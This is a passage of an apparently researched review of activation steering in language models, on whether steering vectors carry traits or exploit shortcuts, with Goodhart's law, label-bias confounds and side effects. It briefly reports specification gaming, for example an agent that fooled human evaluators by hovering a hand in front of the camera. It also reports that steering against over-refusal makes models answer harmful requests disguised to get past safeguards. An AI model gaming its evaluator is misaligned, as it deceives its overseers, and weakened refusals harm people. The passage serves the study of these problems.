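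Comparing activations at later layers can help distinguish interchangeable vectors from separate mechanisms. Sinii and colleagues found that the effects of their early vectors were nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. By the final layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, the average activation shifts from all but the last-layer vector had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other. The last-layer vector's shift had a cosine of about 0.21 with the rest, which fits its separate mechanism. The comparison also needs random vectors as a control, because later layers turn many different changes into shifts along a few directions and could make unrelated vectors look alike.

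## Can an edit pass the test for a trait without carrying the trait?

When several vectors point in different directions and all seem to work, most developers keep the one with the best score, which may come from an LLM judge or a benchmark. They also use this score to choose the layer and the steering strength, so it is both the objective they maximise and their evidence that the edit worked. An edit can raise the score without carrying the trait, and the more candidates a developer tries, the more likely one of them is to do this.

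### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe several of the roughly 60 examples they collected. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block over. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another agent, trained on human feedback, learned to hover a robotic hand between the camera and an object so that the hand seemed to be grasping the object. This last case is the closest to steering with an LLM judge, because the evaluator misperceived the result.

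Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm. They expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm can find intricate solutions that a weaker one would miss. With a steering vector, the developer or an optimisation algorithm does the search that could find a loophole.

Economists have a related idea, known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a regularity seen in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart advised the Bank of England, and the regularities concerned money. McIntyre (2000) explains that they could break down because financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset. Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, later restated the law in general terms. The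 popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms. The simplest is *regressional*: picking the highest score also tends to pick a large error. If a score $M$ is the sum of the true effect $G$ and an independent error $Z$ that averages zero, and both are normally distributed, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \mu + (m-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)},$$

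where $\mu$ is the average true effect. Suppose a developer tries 20 combinations of layer and strength, whose true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points and whose errors have one of 3. The best of the 20 will typically score about 9 points above the average, but only about 6 of those points will be real. Scoring the winner again on new questions removes the part of the error that is due to chance. It doesn't remove a consistent mistake by the judge, such as counting warmth as sycophancy.

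*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when maximising a score leads to conditions where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT towards corrigibility. At a strength of 2, the reply was fluent and the judge gave it the top score on a scale from −5 to +5. At a strength of 10, the reply was degenerate and got the lowest fluency score, but the judge still gave it +3 for corrigibility. The paper therefore filters on fluency when choosing settings. A milder version of the problem is harder to filter out. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) warns that a judge may give some credit to words only weakly related to the concept.

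In *causal* Goodhart, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between score and goal. The BBQ benchmark measures social bias, partly with questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so the right response is "unknown". *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) points out that the bias score for these questions scales with how often the model gives some other answer. If those other answers lean towards stereotypes by 0.6 and make up half of the model's responses, the score is 0.30. A steering vector that makes the model say "unknown" 90% of the time lowers the score to 0.06, even if the remaining answers are just as stereotyped.

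*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own, so it doesn't apply to the vector itself.

### Choosing a vector by its score, or building it from the score

A developer who builds a mean-difference vector from examples and tries it at several strengths uses the score only to choose the strength, because the examples have already determined the vector's contents. Other methods optimise the vector itself, adjusting its thousands of numbers to raise the score. Any direction that raises the score then counts as a solution, whether or not it resembles the model's representation of the trait.

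The best-known comparison of selection and optimisation comes from work on reward models, which predict how much people will like a reply. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then pursued the imitation's score in two ways, by picking the best of $n$ replies and by reinforcement learning. The true score first rose and then fell. For picking the best of $n$, it followed

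$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the new distribution of replies and the original one. The true score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Regressional error of the kind in the formula above can't produce such a fall, because it only makes the true score rise more slowly than the measured one.

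Gao and colleagues found that optimisation and selection looked similar at the same imitation score, and that optimisation by reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in the true score. How hard a developer pushes on a score may therefore matter more than the method. The effect of pushing also depends on how the score's errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors only weaken the benefit of pursuing a score, but if very large errors are common enough, the highest scores can go with achieving less of the goal. A judge that gives high marks to gibberish makes errors of this second kind.

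Some optimised steering vectors do contain shortcuts. Sinii and colleagues trained a last-layer vector for mathematical reasoning that mostly made one Qwen model begin its answer with "To". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the word was "Step", and adding that word to the prompt worked even better than the vector when the model always chose its most likely next word. *Label-free steering* (2026) found that the required answer format can also shape a vector's contents. When answers had to appear in a LaTeX box, the vector for one mathematics benchmark aligned at the final layer with digits, multiple-choice letters and a backslash, the characters that such answers contain.

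These vectors did improve accuracy, so a shortcut can still be useful. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that learned interventions tend to offer a better balance between effect and side effects than methods without optimisation. But a higher score can be weak evidence of what a vector means. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the learned vectors had very low cosines with the plain difference between activations, and retraining from a different random seed gave a vector with a low cosine to the first. Training the model itself carries a similar risk. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like those in a test improved results on that test but not on separate audits.

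### A reasoning repair that changed only the label

Even an unoptimised edit can pass its test without carrying the trait. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos show this with an ordinary mean difference. They gave models pairs of statements and asked whether the second follows from the first ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time.

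| Rule | Example | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice | entailment | 99.7% |
| Transitivity | Alice is taller than Bob and Bob than Charlie, so Alice is taller than Charlie | entailment | 100% |
| No relation to oneself | Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice | contradiction | 0% |
| No transitivity | Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie, so Alice is next to Charlie | contradiction | 0% |

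(The last example is strictly undetermined, since three people can stand in a triangle, but the benchmark has only two labels.)

To repair the failure, Yuan and Vlachos averaged the activations for 100 contradictions that the model had labelled correctly, with worked examples in the prompt, and subtracted the average for 100 that it had labelled incorrectly. All 200 items were contradictions, so the two groups did not differ in problem type. But every success ended with the word "contradiction" and every failure with "entailment". The label was therefore perfectly confounded with success, and the subtraction preserved the difference between the two labels.

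Adding the vector at layer 13 of 16, only on the two failing rules, raised accuracy on those rules to 100% and changed nothing else. Three other models gave the same result. But the correct label for every item under those rules is "contradiction", so a model that always says "contradiction" would also score 100%. And because the vector was switched off for the other rules, the test couldn't show any damage it might do there.

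When Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector to 500 items from the two rules the model already handled, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number of wrong "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298. The result hardly varied across five random samples, and a vector built from a principal component caused a similar fall, to 44.2%. A vector built from failures on MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentences, cut accuracy to 35.4% on items the model had handled well.

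A *logit bias* is a much simpler edit that could explain this pattern. It adds a constant to the model's scores, or logits, for chosen words. Near the end of the network, adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the logits by roughly

$$\Delta z = \alpha\, v^{\top} W_U,$$

where each column of $W_U$ is the output direction for one word. If $v$ lies along the difference between the columns for "contradiction" and "entailment", steering does the same thing as the constant.

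Yuan and Vlachos compared the vector with a logit bias of 3 on three other reasoning benchmarks. Llama's accuracy was the same under both edits, at 50%, 29% and 46%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Llama answered "contradiction" to every question under steering. Its accuracy was therefore the share of contradictions in each benchmark, and any edit that forced the same label would produce the same figures. On CLUTRR, a benchmark about family relationships, accuracy was 50% both before and after steering, although every answer had changed.

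Varying when the edit acts gives better evidence. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. The vector produced the full repair when added only at the label, and no repair when added only during the reasoning. Measuring the cosine between the vector and the two labels' output directions would be a more direct check, which Yuan and Vlachos leave to future work.

The logit-bias explanation doesn't fit every model. A distilled DeepSeek model scored 0% on CLUTRR without steering, because it rarely produced a label in a readable form, and 100% with steering. Yuan and Vlachos attribute the gain to the vector forcing out labels that happen to be correct. But half of the CLUTRR answers are contradictions, so no constant label could score 100%, and the steered model did use both labels. The vector may instead have made the model state answers it could already work out. But a lenient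 search for the label words found the right answer in only 12% of the unsteered outputs, so this explanation is uncertain too. The jump from 0% to 100% shows that the form of the answers changed, but it is weak evidence that the vector repaired the model's reasoning.

### The cross-rule transfer test

Yuan and Vlachos turned their main comparison into a procedure called *cross-rule transfer*:

1. Find related rules that use the same labels and that the unsteered model already gets right at least 95% of the time.
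2. Apply the vector to every item, without switching it off where it might do harm.
3. Measure the fall in accuracy, and count how many new errors use the label that the vector was meant to encourage.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, treat the edit as a general repair. If it falls and the encouraged label accounts for most of the errors, treat the edit as a label bias.

The test works because of the shared labels. Trivia and other unrelated questions, a common check for side effects, would never reveal a bias towards "contradiction", because that word isn't a possible answer.

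The test can be adapted for character traits. Suppose a developer subtracts a sycophancy vector and the model stops agreeing with users' false claims. The developer should then test the model on true claims that the unsteered model already agrees with. If the steered model starts to contradict these too, the vector has reduced agreement in general, and the model scored well partly because the first test contained only false claims.

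Passing the test is less conclusive than the fourth step suggests. A vector that does nothing would pass, so the developer also has to confirm that it fixes the original failure. A vector can also pass by relying on a shortcut that the competent rules don't expose. Failing isn't conclusive either, because a good vector applied too strongly can break things it wouldn't affect at a lower strength.

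### Would a weaker push have worked?

Yuan and Vlachos address that last possibility by varying the strength. They write that strengths up to 0.5 are too weak to repair the failure, strengths of 1.0 and above override the model's answers, and no strength in between works. Their figures for Llama don't fit this account.

| Strength | Accuracy on the original benchmark | Accuracy on CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|
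| 0 | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | 68.3% | 50.0% |

An appendix describes the 100% scores as results on contradictions only. But the 69.6% score without steering must come from the full benchmark, which is about 70% entailments, because the score on contradictions alone would be 0%. Either different rows report scores on different sets of items, or the model answered both kinds of item correctly at a moderate steering strength.

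The second possibility would be compatible with a pure label bias. Suppose the model favours "entailment" by 4 points when that label is correct and by only 1 point when it isn't. Adding 2 points in favour of "contradiction" to every item leaves the first kind at +2 and moves the second to −1, so every answer is right. Adding 5 points turns every answer into "contradiction". The model in this example could already tell the two kinds of item apart, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The edit would improve its answers without teaching it any logic.

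The figures for strength 1.5 don't agree either. To score 68.3% on the full benchmark, the steered model must have got at least 54.5% of the entailments right, even if it made no mistakes on the contradictions. On the separate test of 500 entailments, it got only 40.4% right. The damage at that strength is still well supported, since it appears in several samples and with two ways of building the vector. It is unclear whether every useful strength causes such damage. Reporting accuracy on entailments and contradictions separately at each strength would settle that.

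### A shuffled control that worked too well

As a further control, Yuan and Vlachos randomly reassigned the "success" and "failure" tags before computing the vector. The shuffled vector also "repaired" 100% of the contradictions, even though shuffling should remove the difference between the two sets. They explain that the shuffled vector still lay along the label direction because success and label were so closely linked.

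That explanation is incomplete. If 100 texts of each kind are shuffled into two groups of 100, the groups will usually differ in their share of "contradiction" texts by only about 7 percentage points, so the label's part of the vector should shrink. Yuan and Vlachos rescale the vector to length 1 before using it, which would enlarge what remains. The label could therefore still dominate if it accounts for most of the variation between texts. But its sign would be random, so about half of all shuffles should push the model towards "entailment" and repair nothing. One successful shuffle is therefore weak evidence that the label dominates, while success in about half of many shuffles would be good evidence.

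The paper also describes the two original sets inconsistently. In its discussion of this control, the successes were almost all entailments and the failures almost all contradictions. In the appendix, all the items were contradictions. The label confound described earlier requires the appendix's version. In the other version, the unsteered model answered "entailment" to both sets, so subtracting one from the other would not isolate the label it produced. The shuffled control is best set aside until the sets are clear, which leaves the 298 false contradictions and the test that varied the timing of the vector as the main evidence for a label bias.

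### Testing twenty values against Schwartz's circle

Cross-rule transfer tests for a particular shortcut. A broader approach is to build vectors for many related concepts and check whether the relations between the vectors make sense. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) does this for 20 human values, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle. Compatible values, such as caring and concern for equality, are close together, and conflicting ones are on opposite sides.

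They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with an answer that expresses a value and one meant to be neutral, and used 200 per value. After subtracting the average of all 20 vectors, they computed the cosine between every pair and compared it with the theory's prediction,

$$T_{bb'} = \cos(18^\circ \times k_{bb'}),$$

where $k_{bb'}$ is the number of steps between two values around the circle. Neighbours have a predicted similarity of 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart have 0, and opposites have −1.

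Abootorabi and colleagues tested seven steering methods. In the table, "match" is the rank correlation between the actual and predicted similarities. "Gain" is how many percentage points more often the model chose the answer expressing the target value when steered. Both models are base models, which were not trained to follow instructions.

| Method | How it obtains the edit | Match, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Match, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B |
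|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | averages sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | mean difference | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | rotates towards the mean difference | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | follows a classifier's gradient | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | optimises preferences between answers | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | optimises the answers' probabilities | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
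| COLD-Steer | approximates one training step | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
| No steering | averages ordinary activations | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

OPT and SphericalSteer improved the target score on Qwen by almost the same amount, but only SphericalSteer's directions resembled the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that optimised vectors may rely on shortcuts that change the output without representing the value.

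The claim of similar accuracy is much weaker on Llama, where the three methods based on averages gained 17.6 to 19.9 points and the optimised ones 6.0 to 7.5. Those three methods are also closely related, since SphericalSteer uses the same mean difference as CAA and SAS takes a similar difference between SAE features, so they don't provide three independent confirmations. (Another table in the paper gives CAA's match on Llama as 0.37 instead of 0.50.)

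The averaged methods stayed well ahead with new examples, with a language model's paraphrases of every question and answer, and with a set that favoured examples labelled with only one value. Neighbouring values often occur in the same argument, which could make their vectors similar. With the set that favoured single labels, SAS's match on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31 and CAA's from 0.46 to 0.32, so overlapping labels may account for some of the original match. However, only about half of the examples in that set had a single label, and the match for ordinary activations also fell.

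The reported p-values, as low as $10^{-13}$, overstate the certainty. The 20 vectors form 190 pairs, and the significance test treats these as 190 independent observations. But each vector appears in 19 pairs, so one unusual vector affects all 19. A better test would repeatedly shuffle the names of the values, recompute the correlation, and count how often it is at least as strong as the reported one. The strongest correlations would probably pass, but the smaller ones might not.

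Even if the vectors certainly matched the circle, that wouldn't prove they were faithful, because a model's values need not follow human theory. If a model associates tradition with power more closely than people do, accurate vectors for that model should depart from the circle. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the match fell from 0.51 to 0.33 for SAS, from 0.46 to 0.24 for CAA, and from 0.22 to 0.13 for ordinary activations. The vectors may have become worse, or the training may have rearranged the values they represent. This makes a comparison with human theory hardest to interpret in instruction-tuned models, where developers usually build persona vectors.

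### When steering one value moves the others

Abootorabi and colleagues also tested behaviour. They steered the model towards each value in turn and measured how often it chose the answers expressing each of the other 19. They corrected for some values being easier to shift or having a greater effect on others. If the theory holds, steering towards a value should make the model choose answers expressing neighbouring values more often and answers expressing opposing values less often.

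One of their measures is how steadily the average effect declines with distance around the circle, where 1 means a perfectly steady decline. On Qwen, the four methods that build on the distribution of activations scored 0.33 to 0.83, and the three optimised methods scored 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama, the first group scored 0.43 to 0.99, and the optimised methods scored below zero. This is good evidence of a real difference between the two groups, because the measure doesn't depend on the angles between vectors.

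It is harder to say which group is better. If a developer wants to make a model more caring and change nothing else, an edit that also makes it more egalitarian is less specific. A perfectly specific edit would have no effect on the other 19 values, so it couldn't show a steady decline. The scores for the optimised methods could mean that they affect other values haphazardly, which would be bad, or that they barely affect them, which might be good. To tell which, we would need to know the size of the effects, and small effects would be hard to measure with about 20 test questions per value.

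The target score also had some value as a predictor. Across the seven methods and two models, the rank correlation with one measure of orderly transfer was 0.84 for the match with the circle and 0.78 for the gain on the target value. With 14 data points, that difference is too small to favour either. The circle's advantage was larger on a second measure, which used Schwartz's groups of related values.

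A vector could also raise the target score for all 20 values just by making the model prefer human-sounding answers, because in most of the data, people wrote the answers that express a value and a language model wrote the neutral ones. Subtracting the average vector would remove any such shared preference from the comparison with the circle, but it wouldn't correct the accuracy gains. Abootorabi and colleagues kept the answers similar in length and varied the prompts for the neutral ones, which should reduce the problem. Measuring the gains again on the paraphrased answers, which all come from one model, would show how much of the problem remains.

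### What a good target score is worth

If an edit scores higher on the target trait than both an unsteered model and a random vector, that shows the edit changes behaviour on inputs like those in the test. Sometimes that is all a developer needs. If a vector improves a model's mathematics by making its answers start with "To", the improvement is useful whatever the vector represents.

The score is evidence that a vector carries the trait only to the extent that it separates faithful vectors from those that rely on a shortcut. Suppose 95% of faithful vectors would reach the target score, but so would 70% of shortcut vectors. A developer who began with even odds should be only 58% confident that the vector is faithful after it reaches the target. A failure would be more informative and should lower that confidence to 14%, provided the developer had tried suitable layers and strengths and both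 signs.

Suppose the vector passes a further test that 90% of faithful vectors would pass and only 10% of shortcuts. The developer's confidence that the vector is faithful should rise from 58% to 92%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a few questions on which the trait and the suspected shortcut predict different answers would help more than another hundred of the original kind. The developer should not use those questions to search for the best layer and strength, because the vector would then be chosen partly for doing well on them.

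## What else changes when the edit is applied?

Confounds in the example texts are one cause of side effects, but even a vector free of confounds can have side effects, because it changes activations that the model also uses for other purposes.

### Three kinds of specificity

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) divide specificity into three parts. *General specificity* means an edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. *Control specificity* means it preserves properties closely related to the target. *Robust specificity* means it still preserves those related properties when the inputs change. For example, after an edit against sycophancy, a model should still solve equations, agree with users who are right, and keep agreeing with them when they are rude or write in another language.

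Goyal and Daumé tested two kinds of edit. One is meant to stop models from refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related property is refusing harmful requests, and the changed inputs are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. The other is meant to make models follow a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. The related property is answering correctly without a supplied text, and the changed inputs add an on-topic but irrelevant text.

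The edits were built from 256 examples, using five methods on four models. The table shows results for the mean-difference method, before and after steering. For refusals, the target column gives the percentage of harmless questions answered, and the other columns give safety scores out of 100. For supplied texts, all three columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and model | Target behaviour | Related property | Related property, changed inputs |
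|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, Llama 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Refusals, Qwen 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Refusals, Llama 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Refusals, Gemma 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |
| Supplied texts, Llama 8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Supplied texts, Qwen 7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Supplied texts, Llama 3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
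| Supplied texts, Gemma 2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

Every model did much worse on the changed inputs, but a developer who checked only the first two columns would probably approve most of these edits. The other methods had the same problem. In the refusal task, safety on the changed inputs fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method.

Goyal and Daumé tried to protect the related property by including refusals of harmful requests among the examples to imitate, but this did little for robustness. Without those examples, steering with the mean difference reduced robustness by almost exactly as much in three of the models and somewhat less in the fourth. They compared the steered models only with unsteered ones, so it isn't clear how much of the loss a random vector of the same length would cause.

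### Why a faithful vector can have unfaithful effects

Ordinary steering adds the same vector in every context. Suppose a model refuses a request when its internal reading of danger is above 0. The reading is 5 for a plainly harmful request, and 1 for both a harmless question that sounds alarming and a disguised harmful request. Steering that lowers every reading by 2 makes the model answer the harmless question, as intended, and the model still refuses the plainly harmful request. But it now answers the disguised request too, and no choice of strength can make it answer the harmless question while refusing the disguised request, because both have the same reading.

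Goyal and Daumé found something similar in the models' activations, where disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones. Their other task shows the same weakness. Relying more on a supplied text helps when the text is relevant, but a fixed push increases that reliance even when the text is irrelevant and relying on it hurts.

The right direction may also depend on context. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted trait vectors again after prompting a model to adopt different personas. A trait such as assertiveness had a different representation under each persona, and these differences corresponded to differences in steering effects. A vector taken from the default assistant may therefore work less well when the model adopts another persona.

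Sometimes the intended effect carries over to a new context but the side effects grow. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* steered Gemma-2-2B towards various concepts with prompts in English and four other languages, scoring the answers from 0 to 2. With the mean-difference vector, the concept score rose by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, so a test of the concept alone would have shown no difference between them. But relevance to the user's request fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58.

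Strong pushes can also move activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. Suppose neutral and sycophantic answers are each normally distributed along the vector, with averages 2 standard deviations apart. A strength of 2.5, the highest that Zeng and colleagues used, moves the average neutral answer 3 standard deviations past the sycophantic average. Only about 1 in 740 sycophantic answers would naturally lie that far out. Adding several vectors at once can also push activations too far. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), simply adding personality vectors made perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, rise sharply before the personality scores changed much.

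Later layers also respond nonlinearly. If $b(h)$ is some other behaviour, such as accuracy at arithmetic, its response to a push is approximately

$$b(h+\alpha v) \approx b(h) + \alpha\, g_b^\top v + \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\, v^\top H_b\, v ,$$

where $g_b$ is the behaviour's gradient and the matrix $H_b$ describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Even if the vector is perpendicular to the gradient, the squared term can remain. It grows four times as large when the strength doubles, and it has the same sign whether the developer adds the vector or subtracts it.

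Testing the vector at equal positive and negative strengths separates two kinds of side effect. Suppose accuracy is 80% without steering, 70% at a strength of +2 and 74% at −2. Half the difference between the steered scores (70 − 74) is −2 points, which is the part that depends on the vector's direction. Their average, 72%, is 8 points below the unsteered score, and this drop is general damage that either sign would cause.

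At mild strengths, side effects seem to come mostly from the specific direction used. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* steered three models along about 50 directions each, at strengths low enough to avoid degenerate text, and had a judge score 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. A random direction changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Scores changed almost linearly with steering strength, and allowing for curvature typically explained only about 6% to 8% more of the variance.

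*Does Steering Break Your Model?* also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, a pattern that general damage wouldn't produce.

### Strength and coherence

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores typically peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range and approached zero at the highest strengths.

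A simple calculation reproduces this curve. Suppose the judge can recognise the trait only in coherent answers, and three increasing strengths have these effects:

| Strength | Coherent answers | Coherent answers showing the trait | All answers recognised as showing the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Medium | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| High | 30% | 90% | 27% |

Strengthening the edit further lowers the trait score because so few answers still make sense. A low trait score can therefore result from an edit that is too weak or too strong, and a developer needs the coherence score to tell which.

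A vector computed from more examples can be applied at higher strengths before the collapse, as Bas and Novak found for a "vegan" persona. This is probably because more examples leave less noise in the vector.

*Steering at the Source* compared adding six traits, including humour and sycophancy, with subtracting them. Adding a trait damaged coherence at smaller edit strengths than subtracting it did, and coherence fell more steeply. This may be because a model rarely writes like an extreme character on its own, so adding a trait takes it further from its usual text.

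Standard benchmarks can miss this damage. In *Steering at the Source*, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths that made the model's writing incoherent. A multiple-choice answer is only one letter, so errors probably have little room to accumulate. Perplexity didn't track coherence reliably either. Goyal and Daumé relied partly on MMLU and perplexity to conclude that general abilities had survived. They also used arithmetic problems that require written working, which are better evidence because garbled text would probably lead to wrong answers.

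Whether these side effects are acceptable depends on the alternatives. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compared 23 methods, including prompting and further training, on two Gemma models. It averaged eleven side effects and plotted the result against the strength of the target concept. No steering method made the concept stronger than a well-written prompt did without also causing more side effects. The average weights quite different harms equally, such as lower fluency and greater social bias, so a developer with other priorities might rank the methods differently.

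### Editing three attention heads

The residual stream carries every kind of information, so a vector taken from it may include much that has nothing to do with the trait. *Steering at the Source* tried to avoid this by editing the components that write the trait into the stream. It located them by measuring how much each attention head contributes to the mean difference in its layer. If $u_i$ is the contribution of head $i$ and $u = \sum_i u_i$ is the total, the head's score is

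$$s_i = u_i^\top u .$$

The scores add up to the squared length of $u$, so each one can be read as that head's share of the total. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three heads in layer 20 stood out for all six traits. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had three, in layer 14. Disabling the high-scoring heads made Qwen much less responsive to prompts that asked for a trait, while disabling random heads did not.

The researchers then steered at different places in the model and compared the results at equal coherence. For each place, they found the highest trait score at each level of coherence from 80 out of 100 upwards, and averaged these scores. For humour in Qwen, the average was 17.8 when they edited the residual stream after the MLP and 60.7 when they edited the three heads. In tests of adding and subtracting each trait, editing the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

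The exceptions in Llama all involved adding harmful traits. For hallucination, editing the heads scored 38.5, compared with 56.3 for editing the residual stream just after attention. Head edits that added harmful traits also sometimes reduced general knowledge and instruction-following more than the residual-stream edits did. In two larger models with different designs, similar heads appeared in several layers, so a small set to edit may be harder to find.

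These results are good evidence that where an edit is applied affects how much it damages the text. They are weaker evidence on whether the edit changes only the intended trait. The same three heads contributed most to evil, humour, sycophancy and the other traits, so they seem to control style in general. Editing those heads to add humour could therefore also make the model more sycophantic, even if the text suffers less damage. The study's main comparison didn't measure such effects.

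### Which traits steer well?

Bas and Novak compared steering to telling the model to play the part. The table gives average trait scores for four of their five classes of behaviour.

| Class | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

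They conclude that steering can shift a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. That is plausible, since a vector can make a model sound like a scientist without supplying the details of Curie's life. Results for the fifth class, style and format, varied widely. The model easily adopted double spacing but often failed to write in capital letters.

The ranking is less certain than the explanation. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, character types and styles reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner. Only the poor result for public figures is consistent. They applied all the vectors at one layer of one model, and another layer might suit other behaviours better. The steered answers were also much less coherent on average than the prompted ones (49.3 against about 88), so even the successful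 classes lost coherence.

A high score after steering also doesn't show that steering caused it, because a model may already show the trait strongly before steering, as Feng and colleagues found with "calm" and "dependable". Zeng and colleagues therefore measured the starting score and the gain separately. They studied 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and sorted the traits into three classes, using scores from 0 to 100 averaged over the layers they tried.

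| Class | Score without steering | Gain at a strength of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | at least 70 | at most 10 |
| Steerable | below 70 | at least 10, with an upward trend in at least one layer |
| Intractable | below 70 | at most 10, or no usable contrast between examples |

The next table counts the steerable, natural and intractable traits in each domain, in that order, with the average gain in brackets.

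| Domain | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist behaviour (17 traits) | 10, 6, 1 (18.4) | 10, 6, 1 (11.6) |
| General character (19 traits) | 16, 3, 0 (21.4) | 7, 7, 4 (11.3) |
| Primary-school teaching (8 traits) | 2, 6, 0 (8.1) | 1, 7, 0 (3.7) |
| Carrying out tasks (9 traits) | 0, 9, 0 (3.8) | 0, 9, 0 (2.4) |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out "evil", because that model would not write positive examples of it.

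The models already behaved much as their developers presumably wanted, and steering mostly brought out behavior that training had discouraged. All nine traits for carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Exaggeration had the largest gain from steering in both. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged 7 of the 17 therapist traits desirable. These were all six natural ones and one other, which was desirable only in moderation.

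Some of this pattern comes from the scale. A trait that starts at 92 can't gain more than 8 points, so it will count as natural however strongly the vector acts on it. Subtracting the vector would show whether the vector affects the trait, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this systematically. Averaging over layers can also hide a trait that steers well at only one layer. If a vector raises the score by 45 points at one of five layers and does nothing at the others, the average gain is 9 and the trait counts as intractable.

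The classes are rough. Moving the starting-score cut-off by 5 points changed no labels, but varying the gain cut-off between 5 and 15 changed up to 10 labels in a single model. "Optimistic" in gpt-oss-20b, with a starting score of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, fits none of the definitions, but Zeng and colleagues counted it as steerable. gpt-oss-20b also judged all the answers, including its own.

It may not be possible to tell from a trait's vector how well it will steer. Bas and Novak found no relation between the size of the contrast behind a vector and its trait score (a correlation of −0.045 across the 50 behaviours). Braun and colleagues had found that steering was more reliable when the two sets of examples were clearly separated. The findings are compatible because Braun and colleagues measured the separation relative to the spread within each set.

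### Steering two traits at once

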